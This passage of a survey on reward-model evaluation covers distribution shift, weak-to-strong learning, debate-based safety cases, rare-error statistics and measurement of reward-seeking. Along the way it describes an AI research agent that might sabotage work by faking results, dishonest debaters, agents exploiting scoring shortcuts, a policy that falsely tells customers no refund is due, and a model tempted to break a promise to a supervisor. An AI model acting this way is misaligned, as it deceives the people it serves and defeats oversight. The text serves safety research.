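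The researchers compared the reward model with a rule that picks the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability, without any preference training. Across the shifts, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the rule's. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of test comparisons and with the correct label on only 66%. The cause is unclear. If the reward model had simply learned that probable responses are good, its mistakes should have matched the rule's most closely where the rule worked best on the training data, but that relationship was weak.

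Neither larger models nor other training methods solved the problem. Larger models did better on the large changes but not, on average, in the fault-finding categories. The team collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and tried seven training methods. Even the best method was close to chance or worse on six of the 15. Ordinary fine-tuning was the most accurate method on familiar cases, at 94%. Another method reached only 86% on those cases, but on unfamiliar ones it improved on the probability rule three times as much as fine-tuning did.

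Failure on these shifts is a good reason to distrust a reward model on cases that people can't judge, but success is weaker evidence because people could supply the answers to all 69 test sets. A reward model that predicts what a well-informed person would say could pass every one and still be wrong wherever well-informed people are wrong. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest tests on tasks where language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word. They also point out that average accuracy is not enough if a policy will train against the reward model.

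The 69 shifts are also not a random sample of all possible shifts, so the share that a reward model passes doesn't give its chance of passing the next one. Developers could check the analogy by using the results in seven categories to predict those in the eighth before seeing them. If such predictions fail, a prediction about cases that people cannot judge deserves little trust.

### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

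Developers can simulate the gap between cases people can judge and cases they can't by withholding the answers to hard problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only on levels 1 to 3 of a set of competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5, then used them to judge solutions at every level.

The reward models helped choose among solutions. Weighted voting adds up the reward scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. With this method and 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter policy answered 52.5% of a mixed set of 500 problems correctly. Simple majority voting among 256 solutions never exceeded 46.4% for policies of that size, even those trained on all five levels. Weighted voting had a larger advantage on the hard problems, which led Sun and colleagues to conclude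 that models that evaluate answers generalise to harder problems better than models that generate them.

The reinforcement learning results are less convincing on this point. The best 7-billion-parameter policy scored 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all levels. But on the hard problems alone, training raised accuracy only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more correct answers out of roughly 260. With another training set, the gain was about seven answers. When one run added hard problems to the training and used only the reward model to score them, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%.

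The team also trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and used it to choose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter policy. The chosen programs fully solved 32 of 300 interview-level problems, compared with 18 when the policy wrote a single program. On competition problems, the chosen programs solved 3 of 100, compared with 1 for a single program.

Findings differ on how well training on easy questions generalises to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that models trained on easy questions gain 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. The benefit may shrink when the difficulty gap is large, and the models may have memorised some of the hard answers from public text.

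Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked at smaller steps in difficulty. They measured difficulty by treating thousands of language models as pupils who had all sat the same exams. If model $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and question $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}},$$

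which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. They sorted each of six data sets into ten levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and its benefit faded as the gap grew. Across the widest gaps, it sometimes left a model worse than no training at all. These models answered questions rather than judging answers, so the result does not contradict Sun and colleagues' claim about reward models, but it is a reason to test that claim in small steps.

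Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. The number of steps in the solution had a correlation of 0.49 with measured difficulty in one set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 in the competition problems. To imitate cases that labellers can't judge, a developer should therefore choose test cases that the labellers get wrong. The supplier could have new staff label replies under the usual time limit, train the reward model on those labels, and test it on replies where a specialist who had a full day later overruled the staff.

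### Learning from a weaker judge

In practice, people do label hard cases, and some of their labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues imitated this with a small language model in place of the fallible person:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a much stronger model, the student, on the small model's labels, including its mistakes.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

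They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the ceiling the student had closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{small model's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{small model's accuracy}}.$$

If the small model scores 60%, the student 62% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap between the small model and the ceiling. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question.

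When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference data often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples, because it had begun to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels. The team got a further improvement by first training the student to predict the text of the responses, without the preferences. Combining this with stopping at the peak raised the share recovered to 30–40%. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. The student's error depends on how well the supervisor generalises and how well calibrated it is, and fitting the weak labels too closely can do harm.

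Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Language models learn to predict what people write, so a future model may copy a human labeller's mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. The strong models' training data also probably included human discussions of similar tasks, including correct answers. No such text would exist for tasks beyond human ability.

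In later work, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one set of human preferences and tested them on other sets of the same broad kind, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The models came within about 1 percentage point of the ceiling on familiar data but fell 6.4 points short on the other data sets. The weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points, and the other 5.2 remained even when the models learned from correct labels. Adding a penalty that keeps the reward model's internal representations close to those of the original language model reduced the 1.2 points to 0.2 but did not reduce the 5.2.

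In these tests, changing the data set lowered performance more than the faulty labels did. Some of the shortfall may not be error, because the data sets had different labelling rules and may reward different things. Le and colleagues' results also show why developers should report accuracies alongside the share of the gap recovered. In one case, the gap was only about 0.26 percentage points, so a gain of 2.75 points counted as recovering more than 1,000% of it.

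AI agents have since recovered a much larger share of the gap. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine Claude agents work on the problem using two small open models. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% within five days. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another of their methods failed on code. A third, tested on a production model, improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

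The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their score, which the researchers calculated from the correct labels. Some found shortcuts, such as choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem. Developers would have no such score to guide their search for a method when nobody knows the right answers, so the 97% result is evidence of what is possible with that guidance.

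Other methods use no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. The researchers built a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did better in chat and safety and worse in mathematics and coding.

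Unsupervised elicitation relies on the assumption that the most coherent set of labels is the true one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One of their data sets contains true and false statements that also lean politically left or right. Most methods sorted the statements by politics even when the prompt asked about truth. The team also tried training sets that contained only safe computer commands, and sets that mixed mathematics with political value judgements, where a good method should be unsure about the value judgements. No method was reliable on any of these challenges, including methods trained on easy labelled cases. Combining methods helped only partly. Without known answers, a developer could easily miss such a failure, because labels sorted by politics can be just as consistent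 as labels sorted by truth.

### Helping the judge through debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a judge decides who wins. The debaters pick a disputed part of the argument, then a disputed part of that, until they reach a point small enough for a person to judge, so the judge doesn't have to settle the whole question. If every argument has ten parts and the debate goes five levels deep, checking everything would mean judging 100,000 points, but a single debate reaches only one. Skilled debaters should steer towards the point that decides the answer.

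Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, build a safety case on this idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns an AI agent that carries out research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre, which the company resets after each task. The case has four key claims:

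1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays the game this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The assurance case still depends on a reward model, because a learned model of human judgement decides the debates. That model only needs to be right about the small questions at the end of each debate, and people can check a sample of those. The sample has to come from debates between fully trained debaters, because they have learned to choose points they can win.

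The first claim needs evidence that the agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn it a high reward, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. Suppose a debater never uses a certain kind of good counterargument. Training can't reinforce what the debater never tries, so its results will level off as if it had mastered the game. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing well. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee. They also say the guarantee is much more useful if the reward is sound, since exploring thoroughly under a faulty reward may not lead to better answers.

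To support the third claim, the company continues training the agent while it is in use, because new tasks may differ from the training tasks and the agent may have behaved well only because it was in training. The company still uses debate to judge every answer and action, and it retrains the agent at regular intervals, so the agent faces the same incentives as before. This can correct an error only after it has happened, so the fourth claim is also necessary.

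Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per task, 1 in 200 is bad on average, and sabotage would require 40 bad actions in one task. The average task would contain 10 bad actions, and if errors were independent, 40 would be almost impossible. But if errors cluster, one task could contain 40 bad actions while the average across many tasks stayed at 10, so the developers need evidence about how errors cluster as well as how common they are. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth claims both fail where a single error could be disastrous.

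The best-known objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues reply with a new form of debate in which one side splits its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They believe obfuscated arguments would lose under these rules. The method works only if small changes in the estimates don't alter the conclusion, and Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet that this holds for the questions that matter. When it doesn't hold, the debate returns no answer, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

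Human error is a harder problem. Random mistakes should average out during training, but mistakes that the judges share will not. A research paper written by the agent must pass several debates before the company uses it. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of missing a falsehood, all three debates in a set of three would miss it only once in 1,000 times. But if the judges share a blind spot, all three will miss it. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring such errors in mathematics, where the right answers are available, but they accept that the results may not generalise to how judges perform in other subjects.

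Debate may also be unsuited to establishing some truths. An experienced researcher may sense that a project will fail without being able to prove it step by step, and a false argument can seem valid if a word changes meaning partway through. Experiments have found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but have not found the same benefit when the debaters have little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques are enough to make a strong safety argument using debate.

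### How far away is an unfamiliar case?

All of this indirect evidence depends on how far the real cases lie from the tested ones. Researchers usually call a case "in distribution" if it resembles the training data and "out of distribution" if it doesn't, but these labels are too coarse for language, because out-of-distribution cases don't all carry the same risk. Suppose the supplier's reward model learned from questions about tariffs with two and four price bands. Any question about a different number of bands is then out of distribution. One about three bands falls between familiar cases, one about six bands goes beyond them in one respect, and one in Polish about six bands, from a tenant who shares a meter with a neighbour, goes beyond them in several.

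A general-purpose measure of distance between texts doesn't solve this. Language models represent a text with thousands of numbers, so almost every new text is unusual in some direction, and most of these differences don't affect which reply is better. The probability that a language model gives to a text is a nearly circular measure of unfamiliarity, because it defines unfamiliar texts as those unfamiliar to the model. The probability rule in Clymer and colleagues' study did track the reward model's errors, but its accuracy is known only for cases where the right answers are known.

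A useful measure would respond only to changes in what makes a reply right. It would need to score difficulty for the reward model separately from difficulty for its labellers. Developers would have to be able to calculate it without knowing the right answer, and a policy in training should not be able to make its responses look closer than they are. Above all, the measure would have to predict errors on kinds of shift that were not used to design it. The distances that Saeed and colleagues tested did not do this reliably.

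Until such a measure exists, developers can choose one difference that clearly matters and test it in steps. For heat pumps, the supplier could vary the length of the forecast. It could take homes that installed one 3, 6, 9 or 12 years ago, have the assistant write forecasts from the information available at the time, and check whether the reward model gives the highest scores to those that came closest to the actual bills. The language model behind the reward model may have been trained on data showing how energy prices changed, which would make the test too easy. Even a steady result up to 12 years would leave the last three years of a 15-year forecast untested.

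## How much testing a claim about rare errors needs

Even where people can judge every answer, a test can miss errors because they are rare. Two of the gas and electricity supplier's claims allow at most 1 error in 1,000, and a few hundred correct results would be weak evidence for either. A short calculation gives the number of tests such a claim needs, but the result holds only for cases like those tested. Optimising against the reward model changes which cases matter.

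### The rule of three

Suppose a reward model makes a serious error in a share $p$ of cases, and testers draw $n$ cases independently from the intended use. The chance that they find no errors is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1% and they test 100 cases, that chance is about 37%, so 100 clean results don't rule out an error rate of 1%. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

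$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%.

One error in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/n. A claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs 3,000 tests with no errors, about 4,750 with one or 6,300 with two. Developers have to choose among these plans before they start. If they plan 3,000 tests but allow themselves another 1,750 after finding one error, and pass the reward model if those extra tests find no more, a model with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%.

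A reward model has to be much better than the claim to pass reliably. One that errs in 1 case in 3,000 has a third of the error rate the supplier allows, but it would get through 3,000 tests without an error only 37% of the time. If the supplier ran 10,000 tests and allowed up to four errors, the same reward model would pass 76% of the time, even though the standard would be slightly stricter.

### What weakens a clean result

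The rule assumes that the cases are independent, the labels are right, and nobody used the same tests to choose the reward model.

Suppose the supplier writes 300 billing questions in ten wordings each. If the reward model always gets all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, the 3,000 results count as only 300 independent tests, and the limit is 1%. When $n$ cases come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, a common approximation to the number of independent tests is $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.5, that gives about 545. A test that finds no errors can't reveal the correlation, because there are no errors to cluster. Testers must estimate it from earlier tests that did find errors, or count each group as one test. The 16 drafts of a reply to one question also form a group.

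Wrong labels matter because the rule limits only the errors that checkers notice. If checkers notice 60% of the real errors, 3,000 clean results support a limit of 0.17%, and the original claim needs 5,000 tests. Testers can estimate this share by hiding known errors among the cases, but the correction fails if the checkers miss the same errors as the people who labelled the training data. Checkers also raise false alarms. If they reject 1% of correct results, a perfect reward model will seem to make 30 errors in 3,000 tests. Specialists can review those 30, but they should review a random sample of the approvals just as carefully, or they will correct only the mistakes that count against the reward model.

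Reusing a test set to choose between models can greatly weaken the evidence from an error-free result. Suppose developers save 20 checkpoints of a reward model, each with a true error rate of 0.1%, test them all on the same 3,000 cases and release one that made no errors. Each checkpoint has about a 5% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The developers can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20 to get 0.25%, which raises the number of error-free tests required from 3,000 to about 6,000.

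That correction works for a fixed list of candidates. In practice, developers often study the failures, change the training and test again until a checkpoint passes. Whatever they release will have passed, because otherwise they would have kept going. A sound reward model and one that has only learned to handle the tested cases would therefore produce the same test report. Inventing new tests helps, but developers may then just be continuing until their best searchers stop finding errors. Holding some tests back as a veto is also only a partial solution, because once developers try to fix the problem that caused a veto, the held-back tests have guided the training.

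A separate team can keep the evidence valid by drawing fresh cases for every release decision and reporting only a pass or a fail. It should also require more clean tests at each attempt, starting with about 3,700 at the first, 4,400 at the second and 5,100 at the third. If each increase halves the permitted chance of a lucky pass, the total chance stays below 5% however often the developers try.

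### What optimisation can do to a rare error

Suppose testers sample responses from the reference policy, find no errors, and conclude that the error region contains at most 0.1% of the policy's responses. Best-of-n selection makes any kind of response at most n times as common, so with 16 drafts it picks from the region at most 1.6% of the time. The rate gets that high only if the reward model ranks everything in the region above everything outside it. If the model's error is to underrate good responses, selection tends to avoid the region.

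A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Sort all responses into two bins, inside the error region and outside it. Merging responses into bins can't increase the divergence between two policies. So if the new policy's responses fall in the region with probability $q$ and its divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$,

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le K.$$

The highest $q$ that satisfies this is the worst case. When $p$ is 0.1% and $K$ is 1 nat, it is about 22%, which makes the first term about 1.19 and the second about −0.19. The last column below gives the number of clean tests of the reference policy that would guarantee an error share of at most 1% after optimisation.

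| Optimisation | Worst case if p = 0.1% | Clean tests for a guarantee of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 300 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 4,800 |
| KL limit of 0.1 nats | 3.7% | About 18 million |
| KL limit of 1 nat | 22% | Over $10^{46}$ |
| KL limit of 7 nats | 100% | Over $10^{300}$ |

The supplier's claim allows training to move the policy up to 10 nats from the reference policy. At that distance, 3,000 error-free tests of the reference policy put no limit on the trained policy's errors.

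These are worst cases. The policy that reaches the limit makes every response in the region more likely by the same factor and ignores real differences in quality. Training with a KL penalty can favour such a policy, because the ideal policy under that penalty weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward model overrates everything in the region by just under 0.6 points and scores all other responses equally, the ideal policy is exactly the worst case for 1 nat. Normally, real differences in quality also affect the policy, and the policy may never reach the region during training. Measured curves of the gold reward are a better guide to what usually happens.

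Both bounds also assume that the prompts come from the same source as in the test. If they don't, $p$ itself may be larger. For a system that already exists, the supplier doesn't need the bounds if it tests the winning drafts or the trained policy's own replies directly. In that test, 3,000 clean results again support a limit of 0.1%.

### A guarantee for a new distribution

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds how far a model's average performance on new cases can fall below its performance on a sample. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply it to policies trained on tasks with checkable answers.

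Their main bound allows developers to measure a policy on its own training prompts, but applies a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. The penalty extends the correction for 20 checkpoints to the enormous number of policies that training could have selected. To keep this penalty small, the team compressed each policy's changes to less than 8,000 bits. With between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training prompts, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

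The team's theorem for distribution shift is simpler. Developers collect $m$ prompts from the new distribution, generate $k$ responses to each and score them from 0 to 1. If they chose the policy without using these prompts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true average} \;\ge\; \text{measured average} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The penalty for bits no longer applies, because nobody selected the policy on this sample. Only ordinary sampling error remains, and the deduction for it is 2.4 percentage points with 4,096 prompts, 64 responses to each and 95% confidence. Zhu and colleagues moved policies between mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In nine of the twelve moves, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. The margin was largest for the move from mathematics to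 general knowledge, at 25.9 points. For the move from database queries to mathematics, the guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the base model's measured accuracy.

The theorem requires the new sample. Two reward models could give identical scores to every English reply and opposite scores to every Polish one. Testing on English data could not distinguish them, so a guarantee about Polish needs either Polish cases or an assumption that links the two languages. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail under a shift when there are no labelled data from the new domain.

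The theorem concerns a policy's average reward, but it would work equally well for a reward model if the recorded result were whether each of its scores was right. It would be very inefficient for rare errors, though. Cutting the deduction to 0.1 percentage points takes about 2.3 million prompts with 64 responses each, because the deduction is no smaller when the sample contains no errors. The rule of three, which is designed for samples without errors, needs 3,000 cases.

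### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A model may refuse a prompt every time testers try it and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of responding with dangerous instructions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one among many more prompts.

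They convert each elicitation probability $p_i$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p_i)$. According to extreme-value theory, once scores are high enough, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1 in 100 have elicitation probabilities of at least $e^{-12}$ (6 in a million) and the worst prompt has a probability of $e^{-9}$ (about 1 in 8,000). The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 12 to 9, as the number of prompts grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 1 in 850, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 160.

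The team tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Overall, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth, and the share was 86% when the team used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

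Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, though they point out that attackers may adapt to the model. A similar assumption about responses fails while a policy is being trained, because training changes the distribution of its responses.

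Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem. They estimated how often a small language model, given random input, would have one particular token as its first choice for the next token. They found the right answers by brute force, running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, and picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed the token.

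Their best methods used importance sampling, which means finding inputs that make the rare output likelier, sampling them more often, and correcting for the oversampling. Suppose testers make certain inputs 10,000 times as common, and an error that only those inputs cause then appears in 5% of samples. The original error rate is 5% divided by 10,000, or 1 in 200,000. Unlike an ordinary guided search, this method can give an error rate, because the testers know how much likelier they made each input.

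A different method, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a rare output without needing any examples of it. It splits the model's internal representation of each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning 65,000 samples into over 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is sound only if the two parts vary independently.

On the largest model, which had only four layers, the best importance sampling method was typically wrong by a factor of about 5 and activation extrapolation by a factor of about 9. Always guessing the same value was wrong by a factor of about 14. These figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities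 in real use.

When Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because its search had found no examples, and activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six steps in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance, have a combined chance of one in a million. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. The method did best, or tied for best, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but activation extrapolation beat it when underestimates counted much more. An underestimate is usually the worse mistake for a safety claim, so a method that tends to overestimate has some appeal, and an estimate of zero from a failed search should not count as evidence.

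*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole responses to a fixed request. The method alters a model's internal activations so that harmful responses become common, samples from the altered model and reweights the results. Developers could try sampling from a policy trained to exploit their reward model and reweighting in the same way, since they can calculate how likely each response is under both that policy and the reference policy. They would first need to check the method on errors common enough to count directly.

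### Where testing runs out

An airliner's control software may need to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to check this. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

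Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the bugs developers have already found and fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, which then vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. So engineers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as much testing as before. The same argument applies to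 an ensemble of reward models, or to a filter and a reward model trained on the same labels.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that seldom receive an input but that testers can run quickly. Reward models are also quick to run, so the main obstacle is establishing the right answers. If a person needs five minutes per case, 3,000 cases take 250 hours. A claim of one error in a million needs 3 million cases, or 125 years of full-time work for one person. Testing such a claim is feasible when a program can check the answers, but only for the qualities that the program checks.

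Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and removing one of the rare faults that remain makes little difference. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can show that it didn't. Retraining a reward model is such a repair, so the count of tests without a failure has to restart from zero.

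*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but that the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining different kinds of evidence seems to let engineers establish higher reliability, though not high enough for the most critical systems. If earlier tests and experience with similar models leave the supplier evenly divided between an error rate of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 tests without an error raise the probability of the lower rate to about 95%. The tests alone could not support such a strong conclusion. If the choice were instead between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the same tests would raise the probability only to 57%. The result depends heavily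 on the supplier's prior beliefs, which deserve suspicion. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation are often wrong.

Mathematical proof can rule out some failures without statistics, but Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that it is practical only for systems designed with it in mind. A reward model is a poor candidate for proof because nobody has formally defined what makes one reply better than another. A small program that checks every price in a reply against the billing system is a much better candidate.

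In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can't demonstrate the safety that avionics requires, and questions whether the software has to be that reliable. The supplier can ask the same about its reward model. If a fixed rule sends the emergency number to every customer who mentions a smell of gas, and passes their message to staff, the reward model no longer decides what those customers are told, so the supplier doesn't need to prove that the model would almost never get such a message wrong.

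## What evidence about the reward model shows about the trained model

Suppose the supplier had a reward model that scored every possible reply correctly. If it were used to pick the best of 16 drafts, its accuracy would be almost enough evidence that the replies are good, because the reward model selects every reply that goes out. It would be weaker evidence about a policy trained on its scores, because the policy writes its replies without them once training ends. The policy's behaviour then depends on what it learned from the scores, and policies that learned quite different things can have the same training record.

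### Three policies with one record

Reinforcement learning compares policies by their average reward on the training prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{training}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\,[r(x,y)].$$

If two policies respond identically to every training prompt, they have the same $J$ for any $r$, so a more accurate reward model can't favour one over the other. The policy's behaviour on prompts outside training depends on how the network happens to generalise.

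In this invented example, a supplier trains an assistant on thousands of questions about refunds, and a perfect reward model scores the replies. Training could produce any of three policies. The honest policy works out what the customer is owed and tells them. The score-guided policy works out which reply the reward model will score highest and sends that. The copying policy repeats whatever figure is at the top right of the bill, where the refund always appeared in training. All three give the same replies in training, so they earn the same reward.

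| Policy | Reward in training | New bill layout | Prompt mentions that chats are now rated on how fast they close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.95 | Right refund | Right refund |
| Score-guided | 0.95 | Right refund | "No refund is due", and the chat closes |
| Copying | 0.95 | Wrong figure | Right refund |

The perfect reward model would give the false replies low scores, but it is no longer scoring anything.

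The copying policy resembles a well-known real case, in which a game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. The usual remedy is to add varied cases to the training set, such as bills with other layouts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this may not work on the score-guided policy. As long as that policy predicts the scorer correctly, it earns full reward on the added cases too, so training doesn't correct it.

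### Reward-seeking and how to measure it

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it internally represents its grader and its beliefs about what earns reward guide its actions. The grader may be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. "Belief" here can simply mean information stored in the model that affects what it does.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A simple agent that spins a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a reward model. A coding model that could fake its test results, and refrains only because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking. It behaves exactly as intended, so a reward model's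 scores would not reveal the reward-seeking.

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader prefers is an unreliable way to measure this, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the information stored in the model:

1. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing, and a matching set where another authority prefers the opposite.
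2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The documents described only what each authority rewards, not how AI models behave, so the model couldn't simply imitate an example. They included an opposing authority because an earlier version of the method failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents about a fictional EU law on coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and followed it. The model can't make that inference when the documents set two authorities against each other.

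If $R$ is the rate of some behaviour, the measure is the difference in log-odds between the copy whose grader favours the behaviour and the copy whose grader opposes it:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_{\text{favours}}}{1-R_{\text{favours}}} - \ln\frac{R_{\text{opposes}}}{1-R_{\text{opposes}}}.$$

To validate the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned that way. This is plausible, but a method slightly biased towards the grader would produce the same result.

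They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that built up the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. For each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three harmless choices of coding style and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the other three authorities grew during the run. Preferences among those three changed much less. The team examined several alternative explanations, including the possibility that later checkpoints absorb documents better and so enlarge any existing preference, and found none sufficient. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

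Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool.

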